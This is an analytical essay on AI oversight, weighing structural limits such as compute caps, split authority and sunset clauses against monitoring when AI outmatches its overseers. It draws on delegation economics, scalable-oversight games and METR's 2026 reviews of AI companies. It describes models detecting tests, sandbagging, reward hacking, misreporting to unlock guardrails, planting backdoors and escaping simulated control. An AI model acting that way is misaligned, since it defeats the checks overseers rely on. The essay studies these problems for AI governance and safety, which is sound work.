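# Whether structural limits must replace monitoring once AI outmatches its overseers

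## What it means to outmatch an overseer, and what a structural limit is

Oversight of advanced AI is how outsiders keep in check the organisations that build or use the most capable AI systems. The overseer can be any person or institution charged with this, such as an inspectorate, a court, a parliament or an outside evaluator. Most oversight is review, also called monitoring, in which the overseer watches what the organisation does and judges whether it was acceptable. A growing number of researchers are asking what happens to review when the organisation's AI is far more capable than the overseer, and whether limits fixed in advance would work better.

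Suppose several governments jointly run a project to build advanced AI, and a panel of inspectors must decide whether the project may start training a successor system two months early. The project's current AI systems wrote the plan, the justification and the risk assessment, and they also answer the inspectors' questions. When one inspector asks about an odd assumption on page 212, the systems send back a convincing explanation within a minute. The panel can approve or refuse the plan, but it cannot tell whether the plan is sound or merely persuasive, because everything it knows about the plan came from the AI systems whose work it is meant to check.

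These inspectors are outmatched, meaning they can no longer evaluate the body's actions or reasons independently. The capability gap is how far the body's abilities exceed theirs. Parts of this situation already exist. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people who check only the agents' outputs do not reliably catch their errors. Today's agents often detect when someone is testing them and behave differently, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that far more capable ones might commit covert violations that people could not readily detect. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees no settled method for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but an outsider can hardly tell whether training simply taught the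 models to do well on them.

A structural limit is a constraint, fixed in advance, on what the body can do, and it applies without anyone judging the body's conduct case by case. Four kinds matter most for AI. Distributed control of compute divides the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI among several parties, so that none can use the whole alone. This works as a limit because anyone who holds a trained system's model weights, the numbers that make it up, still needs enough compute to run it. Because engineers count training compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), a rule can also set a numerical ceiling on it. Split authority requires several independent parties to consent before a decision takes effect. A sunset clause ends a power or a mandate on a set date unless someone renews it. Rival bodies are two or more separate organisations of similar capability, each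 able to check the others.

Under limits like these, a training run might need the consent of three governments and chips that two of them control. The panel's inspectors would then have to establish only whether the consents came in and whose chips are running, and would not need an opinion on page 212. But the rule would block the early start even if it was right, say because the successor would repair a dangerous flaw in the current system. This weakness is called rigidity. The other standing weakness is evasion, which means defeating a limit's purpose while obeying its letter or finding a way out of it. For example, the project might call its training run a test.

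Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, draw a similar line between oversight and control. Oversight needs an overseer who understands the system well enough to detect failures. They point out that a second reviewer can catch what a tired or careless first reviewer missed, but further review does not help when reviewers lack the understanding to recognise that kind of failure. Control needs either a human judging in real time or limits defined beforehand. A fuel injection pump runs too fast for human supervision, so engineers fix its limits in the design, which works because they know the whole system and every situation it will meet. Nobody has a specification this complete for a general AI system.

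That requirement is harder for some limits to meet than for others. A rule meant to prevent every harmful action would need a full list of harmful actions. Drafting a rule that no training run starts without three signatures is a much smaller problem, though it still requires defining "training run" and "signature".

### Why the ordinary checks might fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues in detail that review fails past a certain point. Rost first finds that several theories of legitimate power assume the governed can evaluate those who govern, a condition the paper names "cognitive comparability". John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons their rulers give. Philip Pettit counted people as free only if they can contest power over them, which requires being able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz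 allowed that an authority could be legitimate without being understood, provided that its subjects can assess its track record. Rost says the condition has gone unstated because it has always held among humans.

Rost next divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions, following the political scientist Mark Bovens. In ordinary institutions, one of these can fail while the others still work. A central bank may be opaque about its reasoning and still have to defend its policy before a legislature, whose staff economists can see whether inflation met the target. If the defence is poor, politicians can replace the bank's leadership.

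Rost argues that under a large capability gap, open records, hearings and sanctions fail together. Opening the records achieves little if no reader can follow them, and a hearing achieves little if the committee cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Sanctions are the most workable of the three, but they work only if the AI cannot get round them and somebody knows when to impose them. Each check depends on the overseer's ability to evaluate the AI independently, so once that ability is gone, another check of the same kind adds little safety.

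Overseers could judge an AI by its results without evaluating its reasoning. Rost considers this the best route to legitimate AI authority but finds a regress in it. Results have to be measured, a very capable system can anticipate and shape the measures, and deciding whether a measure still captures what people care about may require abilities the overseers lack.

Rost calls a gap "radical" when the overseer's capacity to evaluate no longer sustains the usual mechanisms, so those mechanisms fail under a radical gap by definition. The substantive claims are that they fail together and that real AI systems will open a gap of that size, and no definition can settle the second. Much also depends on Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility. Better tools may restore the check if people cannot follow an AI's reasoning only because they lack the tools to read it, but not if the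 reasoning exceeds what a human mind can follow even when fully laid open. Rost expects incomprehensibility and concedes that the verdict on legitimacy would soften considerably if the problem turned out to be opacity.

### Six tests and the power to switch off

Rost applies six tests to an imagined case in which a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, holds a narrow public office under a constitution. The arrangement fails four of the tests for structural reasons, meaning that no way of building it would avoid those failures.

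- Legitimacy fails because citizens cannot assess the reasons for decisions that bind them.
- Non-domination, Pettit's standard, fails because the system could interfere arbitrarily in people's lives whether or not it ever does.
- Subsidiarity, the principle that power stays at the lowest level able to use it well, fails because a system that does everything better keeps attracting new tasks. Legislatures hand over more of them voluntarily, emergencies push the system beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are blurred to begin with.
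- Institutional resilience fails because everything depends on one system.

The other two tests are accountability and corrigibility, which is the power to correct the system or shut it down. Rost classes failures of both as contingent on technical progress, but admits that the way the accountability checks fail together looks more structural than "contingent" suggests.

Rost thinks better institutional design might repair two of the four structural failures. Several AI systems that check one another would remove the single point of failure, which is close to the idea of rival bodies. Boundaries on a system's mandate that an independent reviewer can enforce would slow the spread of tasks. This second remedy is a fixed limit, but it depends on the reviewer being able to tell when the system has crossed it. Rost sees no institutional repair for the other two failures, which concern legitimacy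 and non-domination, and calls for new political theory.

Shutdown presents a near-paradox, because a system that outmatches its overseers and still accepts correction is accepting constraints it could overcome. It might do so because it has the right values, but then someone has already solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. Its architecture might make escape impossible however clever it is, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture at that level of capability. Or it might not be capable enough to escape, which contradicts the starting assumption. Rost also leaves open the possibility that a capable system might conclude for itself that accepting correction is wise, but is unsure whether this differs from having the right values.

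The historical parallel is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes this success to the dictator's bounded advantage in capability, a society that expected him to step down, and credible consequences if he refused. Where such conditions weakened, emergency powers tended to spread and persist.

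Rost's argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to move from review to structural limits, at least if those limits exist only on paper. The AI Rost imagines already operates under several such limits. It has a bounded mandate, human institutions can override it, and its authority lapses without periodic renewal. Rost argues that the capability gap erodes these same limits.

Rost's paper also concerns an AI that holds office itself, whereas an international AI project would be an organisation of people who use AI. People can lose their jobs or go to prison, and they have to live among those they govern, so some of the sanctions that Rost rules out for an AI would work on them. Independent evaluation would still be unavailable, and the project's own staff may be as outmatched by their systems as the inspectors are. Rost's conclusion mentions "structural constraints strong enough to prevent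 arbitrary interference regardless of the agent's capability" as one thing a more hopeful theory would need, but leaves open whether any exist.

### What six existing arrangements add

A companion study, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), applies the same six tests to existing arrangements, with ratings of strong, adequate, strained or failing. The arrangements range from software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, which performs about as well as untrained volunteers, to the leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) nuclear inspections serve as an outside comparison.

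| Arrangement | Corrigibility | Resilience | Accountability | Subsidiarity | Legitimacy | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software, US courts | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
| US regulation of medical AI devices | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| EU AI Act | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
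| IAEA inspections (comparison) | Strained | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Strained |
| Voluntary company commitments | Strained | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Failing |

With the IAEA left out, the number of strained or failing marks runs 3, 1, 3, 4, 6 as the AI becomes more capable. Rost acknowledges that this apparent trend is weak evidence, and the ratings are best read as hypotheses. One person devised the tests and gave all the ratings. A more serious problem is that the weakest institutions oversee the most capable AI in the sample. The UK institute, for example, fails on corrigibility because it has no legal power to block a release, and it would lack that power even if the models were simple. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, and Rost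 accepts that ordering the cases by the age of the institution would fit about as well. The ratings also describe early 2026, before Anthropic committed that September to giving outside evaluators employee-level access.

Two of these hypotheses are important for structural limits, because corrigibility and resilience seem to depend more on good design than on the size of the gap. The proposed reason is that neither requires the overseer to understand the system. A regulator can order a shutdown without knowing how the machine works. This is in tension with the earlier paper's doubts about shutdown, but the two can be reconciled, since enforcing the order requires physical or legal control of the system, and knowing when to give it requires review. A sunset clause removes the need for that review because the power ends by default.

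The other hypothesis, drawn from the nuclear comparison, is that a limit on something countable, such as chips, might remain checkable even when overseers are too outmatched to judge what an AI can do or intends. IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as clever as the people they inspect. Tests of an AI can reveal that it has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one, especially when the model detects that it is being tested. However, the companion study also examines a real limit of this kind, a US scheme that specifies in advance which changes a manufacturer may make to an adaptive medical device. Rost rates it the most transferable idea in the sample but still expects it to stop working once a system can game the boundaries.

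### Three claims that often run together

An overseer who cannot evaluate anything gives verdicts that carry no information, and these may do harm by lending approval to whatever the body under review wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that approval becomes largely formal when a reviewer lacks usable evidence, time or authority. But the failure of review does not by itself show that limits must replace it. That conclusion also requires that limits still work where review fails, and that review cannot be rescued. *Superintelligence and Law* describes one possible rescue, in which advanced AI systems evaluate one another on behalf of humans. Experiments are needed to show how often a weaker overseer succeeds with such help.

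A more modest claim is that limits must be added to review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes this view, arguing that bounded permissions and independent authorisation keep the body's activity within a range that people can still assess. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want an outside supervisor with the authority to stop a short list of actions, an expiry date on every AI agent's instructions, and published conditions that a company must meet before its next major step. Their model is the stock exchange, which halts trading at a level set in calmer times. They think such rules still require judgement, because the rules "relocate it into defining, measuring, and verifying the trigger". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same weakness in emergency kill switches, which work only if somebody foresaw the event that should trigger them.

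The remaining claim is that neither monitoring nor structural limits work once AI far outmatches its overseers, so AI must never be allowed to outmatch them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave today's safe applications in use. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November 2026), makes a milder proposal for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should sit or who would check compliance. Such a cap is itself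 a structural limit, applied while AI is being built, before anyone uses it. OpenAI's version is meant to keep review possible.

People who hold one of these positions often argue as though they had proved another. Evidence that inspectors miss things supports all three about equally. Choosing between them depends on whether a growing capability gap weakens limits more slowly than it weakens review. The gap can weaken a limit at several points, because somebody has to draft it, verify that the body is keeping to it, decide on exceptions and renewals, and enforce it against the body's wishes. A limit has a good chance of outlasting review if it needs little judgement at any of these points. If it needs an expert verdict at each of them, it is effectively a form of review and should fail at about the same time.

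## When a fixed limit does better than review: a model and four oversight games

Economists have studied a version of this choice since 1977, when Bengt Holmström defined the delegation problem. A principal must leave a decision to an expert who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot check what the expert knows or pay the expert for honesty, and so can only choose in advance which decisions the expert may take. An outmatched overseer is in roughly this position, as is a bank supervisor, since banks know their own loans better than any official and can gain by understating the risk.

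Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, describe how giving an expert freedom lets it use its knowledge but also lets its bias into the decision. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate ceilings on tariffs, and each government then picks any rate up to its ceiling. A government knows how hard its own industries are pressing for protection, and its trading partners do not. Amador and Bagwell work out conditions under which a plain ceiling is the best agreement the governments could sign. Their model also explains why many governments charge less than their ceilings allow, since a government under little pressure doesn't want to go higher. The trading partners only have to check the tariff, without judging whether the pressure was real. Bagwell and Amador (2019), in *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation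 Authority*, apply the same reasoning to the tariff-negotiating power that US law has delegated since 1934.

Instead of setting a ceiling, a principal could permit a short list of decisions or ban a range in the middle. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the expert's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

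### The standard example

Suppose the decision is how large the AI project's next training run should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right size, θ, depends on facts that only the project's experts understand, and every value is equally likely. The experts always prefer θ + b, where b is their bias towards larger runs. The loss is the squared distance between the size they choose and θ, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

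Experts who may choose freely pick θ + b every time, which gives the overseers a loss of b², or 0.09 when the bias is 0.3. Overseers who ignored the experts and fixed every run at 0.5 would lose about 0.083 on average, which is slightly better than letting experts this biased choose freely.

If the overseers impose a cap, the experts choose θ + b when it fits under the cap and the cap itself otherwise. The best cap equals the average right size among the cases where it binds, since otherwise moving it a little would help. For biases between 0 and ½, this gives a cap of 1 − b. With a bias of 0.3, the best cap is 0.7, the midpoint of the range of θ, from 0.4 to 1, where it binds. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the general condition for the best cap and credit Holmström with proving that a single range of permitted decisions is optimal in this setting.

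With the cap at 0.7, three things can happen.

- When θ is below 0.4, the cap does not bind and the experts overshoot by the full 0.3. These cases contribute 0.036 to the average loss.
- When θ is between 0.4 and 0.7, the cap stops the experts at 0.7. The run is still too large, but by less than they wanted, and these cases contribute 0.009.
- When θ is above 0.7, the right size is against the rules. The run is too small by up to 0.3, and these cases contribute another 0.009.

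The total is 0.054, 40% below the loss from free choice. The general formula is b² − 4b³/3. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) derive the same formula for a powerful AI system when an unbiased monitor sets its permitted actions.

This improvement comes with a loss of flexibility. The cap binds in 60% of cases, and in half of those it forbids the right decision. The experts would know this each time and could truthfully say so, but the overseers would still have to refuse them. Even so, a capped run is never further from the right size than the run the experts would have chosen freely, because the shortfall never exceeds 0.3. This would not hold under a tighter cap.

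### Adding review that sometimes works

The following extension adds review to the standard example. It is only an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Let p be the probability that reviewers catch the experts' choice and correct it to θ, and let q be the probability that the cap holds. When review fails or the experts evade the cap, the experts get the outcome they wanted.

The loss is then (1 − p)b² with review alone and b² − 4qb³/3 with the cap alone, so the cap does better whenever 4bq/3 is greater than p. For a bias of 0.3 (b = 0.3) and a cap that always holds (q = 1), review does better only if reviewers succeed more than 40% of the time.

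The break-even point depends on the experts' bias and the cap's reliability. With a bias of 0.1 it falls to about 0.13, because experts with so little bias need little restraint. With a bias of 0.3 and a cap that the experts evade half the time, it is 0.2. The comparison turns on the ratio of p to q, so a widening capability gap favours the cap only if it weakens review by a larger proportion than it weakens the cap.

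Nothing so far requires overseers to choose between a fixed limit and review. The table shows the average loss for a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7 that always holds, assuming that the success of review does not depend on θ.

| Chance that review succeeds | Review alone | Cap alone | Both, and reviewers may lift the cap | Both, and reviewers may not lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.081 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
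| 40% | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 80% | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

If reviewers may lift the cap when they find that a larger run is right, combining the cap with review works better than either one alone whenever review's success rate is between 0 and 100%. If they may not, the cap makes results worse once review succeeds more than 80% of the time, because it then blocks more good decisions than bad ones. Overseers could avoid this by loosening the cap as review improves. Weak review is worth keeping in both cases, since even a 10% success rate lowers the loss a little.

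Anyone who wants limits to replace review therefore needs a further argument. One is cost. Each successful review saves less once the cap is in place, because the cap has already prevented some of the damage. At a 10% success rate, review is worth only about 0.005 on this scale, and inspectors, hearings and delays could easily cost more. A second argument is capture, where reviewers come to want what the experts want. A reviewer with the power to lift the cap could then return the decision to the experts.

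The argument from false reassurance shows how adding review can leave overseers worse off. Suppose they believe review succeeds 80% of the time and loosen the cap accordingly. If reviewers cannot lift the cap, the best cap under that belief is about 0.87. But if review actually succeeds only 10% of the time, the average loss is about 0.055, slightly more than under the original cap with no reviewers. The harm comes from the overseers' trust in review, so they could avoid it by setting the cap as if there were no reviewers.

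### The escape clause

Many real rules combine a limit with review by letting people apply for an exception. For example, a company's division managers can spend up to a budget limit but must submit documents for approval to spend more. Germany's fiscal rule allows extra borrowing after natural disasters and in unusual emergencies, with parliament's consent. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2016) prove that a limit with audited exceptions is the best rule when audits are cheap enough. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap audits become, because the limit already handles ordinary cases well.

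They assume that an audit always reveals the truth, which an outmatched overseer cannot count on. In the standard example, suppose that a successful audit leads to the right run size and a failed one gives the experts the size they want. The escape clause then improves on a strict cap only if audits succeed at least roughly 70% of the time, whatever the bias. At a 10% success rate, most of the cap's benefit disappears, because the experts apply for exceptions and usually get them. Poor review does little harm when the cap is strict, but it can undo the cap when reviewers can grant exceptions, so for an AI project the procedure for granting them is as important as the size of the cap.

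### When nobody knows the bias

Overseers in the standard example know exactly how biased the experts are. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises the classic models for assuming this, since nobody knows exactly how biased an AI system is. Bergemann and colleagues solve the example for an overseer who knows only how likely different biases are. Within certain bounds, one common cap is still the best rule, and the overseer sets it using the average of the squared bias.

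Uncertainty about the bias strengthens the case for a limit in this example. Suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its average is still 0.3. The best cap falls from 0.7 to about 0.64. The loss under the cap rises from 0.054 to 0.057, while the loss from free choice rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Review alone would have to succeed about 56% of the time to match the cap, up from 40%.

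Instead of setting a single cap for all AI systems, an overseer could test each one and set its cap by the result, much as AI companies already make releases depend on tests of what a system can do. Bergemann and colleagues show that the value of testing depends on how bias varies with capability. If more capable systems are also more biased, the overseer would like to give them tighter caps. But a capable system can sandbag, deliberately doing badly on the test to get the looser cap meant for weaker systems, so testing does no better than a single cap. If more capable systems are less biased, testing works perfectly in their model, because a weak system cannot fake an ability it lacks and a strong one gains nothing by hiding its own.

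Limits that depend on what the overseen body reports have a similar weakness. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful* (2026) considers people who tell an AI agent what they want and let it act for them under a guardrail. If the guardrail blocks someone's best action but a false report would unlock it, that person does better by lying. A compute cap that exempts tests would create the same incentive to report falsely.

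### What else the example assumes

The 0.4 break-even point rests on several more assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal for AI.

- The overseers can measure whatever they cap, as they might with the size of a training run.
- The experts' bias has a known direction. A cap on size does nothing about a project that spends too little on safety testing, which would need a minimum instead.
- Damage grows smoothly with the size of the error. If runs above a certain size could cause a catastrophe, a low cap would be worth far more than the example suggests. If the catastrophe came from blocking an urgent repair, the cap would be worth far less.
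- The experts already know the right answer. Ball and Gao study an expert who must work to find it out, and a tight limit weakens the reason to do that work, since the expert has less use for what it learns.
- Review and the cap fail independently. If the cap failed exactly when review failed, it would add nothing to review. Rost's claim that accountability checks fail together is a warning about this, and the value of a limit depends on its failing for different reasons.

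The formula also treats p and q as known, but in practice overseers would have to estimate both. Experiments can at least give a rough estimate of p.

### Four games between unequal AI systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight, and related each model's results to its general ability.

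They scored both on the Elo scale from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about once in eleven games. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different AI models. They also gave each model two ratings in each game, one for its skill as the overseer and one for its skill as the overseer's opponent.

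Next they fitted a curve relating skill in each game to general ability. They expected the curve to be flat while models are too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once models play as well as the game allows. They confirmed this shape in a simple counting game, where the strongest models levelled off once they had found the winning strategy. In the oversight games, the slope of the straight section matters most. When both sides advance together, progress in AI helps oversight if the overseer's line is steeper and makes it harder if the other side's is.

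The games differed in what counted as success for the overseer. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the overseen system is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer succeeds if | Whose skill rose faster with general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | a judge picks the correct answer after two models argue for opposite ones | The overseer's | 51.7% |
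| Mafia | a group of players votes out the one hidden opponent in time | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | the other model produces no working hidden flaw in a program, or the overseer flags it | The other side's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | a narrator model rules that the AI in a simulated story has not escaped | The overseer's | 9.4% |

A Debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, which makes the Debate figure look far better than the others. The judge does only about 3% better than chance. In Mafia and Wargames, overseers benefited more from general ability than their opponents did, but they still had a low success rate because a weak overseer starts with so much less ability.

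One result from Backdoor Code is more encouraging for review. Among the models Engels and colleagues tested, stronger ones won more often because they were better at producing a flaw that worked. The stronger models' working flaws were no harder for overseers to spot than those from weaker models.

### Overseeing in stages

The success rates in the table already include the help overseers get from trusted AI models. Engels and colleagues assume that people use a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the target. The capability gap is smaller at each stage, but every stage must succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

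Whether extra stages help depends on the game. Suppose neither side has an advantage at equal ability and both improve at the same rate. Crossing 400 points in one stage succeeds about 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the game instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one stage succeeds 50% of the time and two stages about 58%. Extra stages therefore help only when the game already favors overseers. Engels and colleagues found the best number of stages for each game, and the table's success rates assume that number.

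They also point out that oversight may have to succeed many times. If each new generation of AI brought a separate 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven generations. The same arithmetic applies to a structural limit that the overseen body tests repeatedly.

### Setting the games beside the break-even point

Review matches the cap at a success rate of 40%. The rates in Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames are well below that, and so is the rate in Debate after adjusting for guessing. At the Mafia rate, the cap would still do better than review if it held only about a third of the time. At the Backdoor Code and Wargames rates, it would need to hold about a quarter of the time.

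The comparison is only an illustration, since its two halves measure different things. In the economic example, p is the chance that reviewers put a decision exactly right, while the games record wins and losses. The bias of 0.3 is arbitrary, and a smaller one would favour review. Most importantly, the games provide no estimate of q, because nobody in these experiments tried to hold a strong model to a fixed limit. The results show that review can become weak, but not whether fixed limits would hold.

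The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. Engels and colleagues tested 14 models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points, then extended the fitted lines to the larger gap. They ran most of the tests between February and April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, far behind the systems of late 2026. The models also opposed oversight because their instructions told them to, and a model with such aims of its own might behave differently. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The finding most likely to hold up is that the result depends on the task, so an overseer who does well at one kind of review may fail at another.

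### Giving the overseer AI help

If review fails because overseers are too weak, one answer is to strengthen them. Debate is an early attempt at this, in which two strong models expose each other's weak arguments to a less able judge. Engels and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues in which interacting with a stronger model could improve a judge's accuracy.

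Bergemann and colleagues report that in a newer experiment, Kenton and others (2026) had a second model criticise the work of the model in training before an AI judge scored it. This reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. The critic made the judge's scores more reliable, which is direct evidence that AI help can improve review. The experiment does not establish how large a capability gap such help can bridge.

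Bergemann and colleagues also ask what a weak monitor could achieve in theory. Their monitor can tell how biased the stronger system is, perhaps by reading the reasoning the system writes as it works, but it does not know the right action and could not do the task itself. They compare three powers the monitor might have. The losses below are for a system with a bias of 0.3 and an unbiased monitor.

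- If the monitor can only approve the system or replace its decision with a fixed default, the loss is about 0.083.
- If the monitor can set a cap, the loss is 0.054.
- If the monitor can set the system's rewards, the loss is zero.

The last result is possible because developers can set an AI system's rewards at no cost, whereas the delegation problem rules out payments to the expert. In the training-run example, a penalty of 0.6 for each unit of size would exactly cancel a bias of 0.3. The system would then choose the right size out of self-interest, and the monitor would never need to know what that size was. In the same way, an inspector who could not judge the project's plan might still keep the project honest.

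This is the best theoretical case for review in these papers, and it depends entirely on how well the monitor reads the system's bias. A system that could disguise its aims would receive the wrong penalty. The monitor's own bias matters too, because a monitor that controls the rewards steers the system towards what the monitor wants. By Bergemann and colleagues' formula, such a monitor does better than the 0.7 cap only if its own bias is below about 0.23. They also design a set of reward schemes that makes honesty the monitor's best choice if the designer knows an upper bound on the monitor's bias. An overseer who could trust neither the monitor nor the system would be safer with the cap.

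Help for overseers must also keep pace with the systems they oversee. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models a race between oversight and capability in which a fixed share of effort goes to oversight. Whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on how strongly progress in each field feeds further progress. The size of the share affects that outcome only when the two feedbacks are exactly balanced. If capability had the stronger feedback in this model, a laboratory that doubled the share would improve oversight's position for a time, but oversight would still fall behind.

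## Outside review of AI companies in 2026

A few small organisations, invited in by AI companies, do most of the outside review of the most capable AI systems. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. During 2026 it examined the safety claims of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and investigated a serious incident at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. METR's staff could still question a company's reasoning and reach a different conclusion, so they were not yet outmatched. But they often had only part of the evidence, and at OpenAI even that was so extensive that they needed AI systems to read it for them.

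### Who may look and who may publish

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let evaluators study internal models and the raw reasoning those models write as they work. METR could publish only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

Outside assessors gained wider access to AI companies in the autumn. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company computers, office space and access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) with the older terms that still governed one METR review that October.

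| Arrangement | What evaluators may see | Who decides on publication | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report | METR, unless Anthropic vetoes it | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Anthropic, embedded METR team | Internal tools and systems, almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors | METR | Require redactions of sensitive information, but not veto a report |
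| OpenAI, four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within the scope agreed with each assessor | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. It says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

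Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Staffing may be the easiest of these problems to fix, since METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

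Even without a veto, a company can redact much of a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, but outsiders cannot repeat an analysis of evidence they are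 not allowed to see.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The review under the older terms covered Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), particularly its section on misalignment, meaning AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to pervade its models. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and alignment tests. It also argues that its safeguards would probably limit any remaining harm. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

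Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that this rating was right. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

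Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

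A "low" risk rating is weak evidence if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the true risk is high, and that the methods give a low rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give a low rating 70% of the time when the risk is high, a low rating reduces the 20% only to about 16%. If they make that mistake only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's doubt about detection weakens the reassurance even though METR agreed with the rating. METR's main reason for agreeing also disappears as models become more capable, and a low rating would then have to be justified by the safeguards and tests that METR trusted less.

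The same risk report covers the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold in advance, but deciding whether a model had crossed it still took expert judgement, and experts could disagree. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, attributes part of the difficulty to the saturation of Anthropic's best task-based tests, on which its models did so well that the tests could no longer measure further progress.

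Outside review sometimes changes what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions to the public report.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

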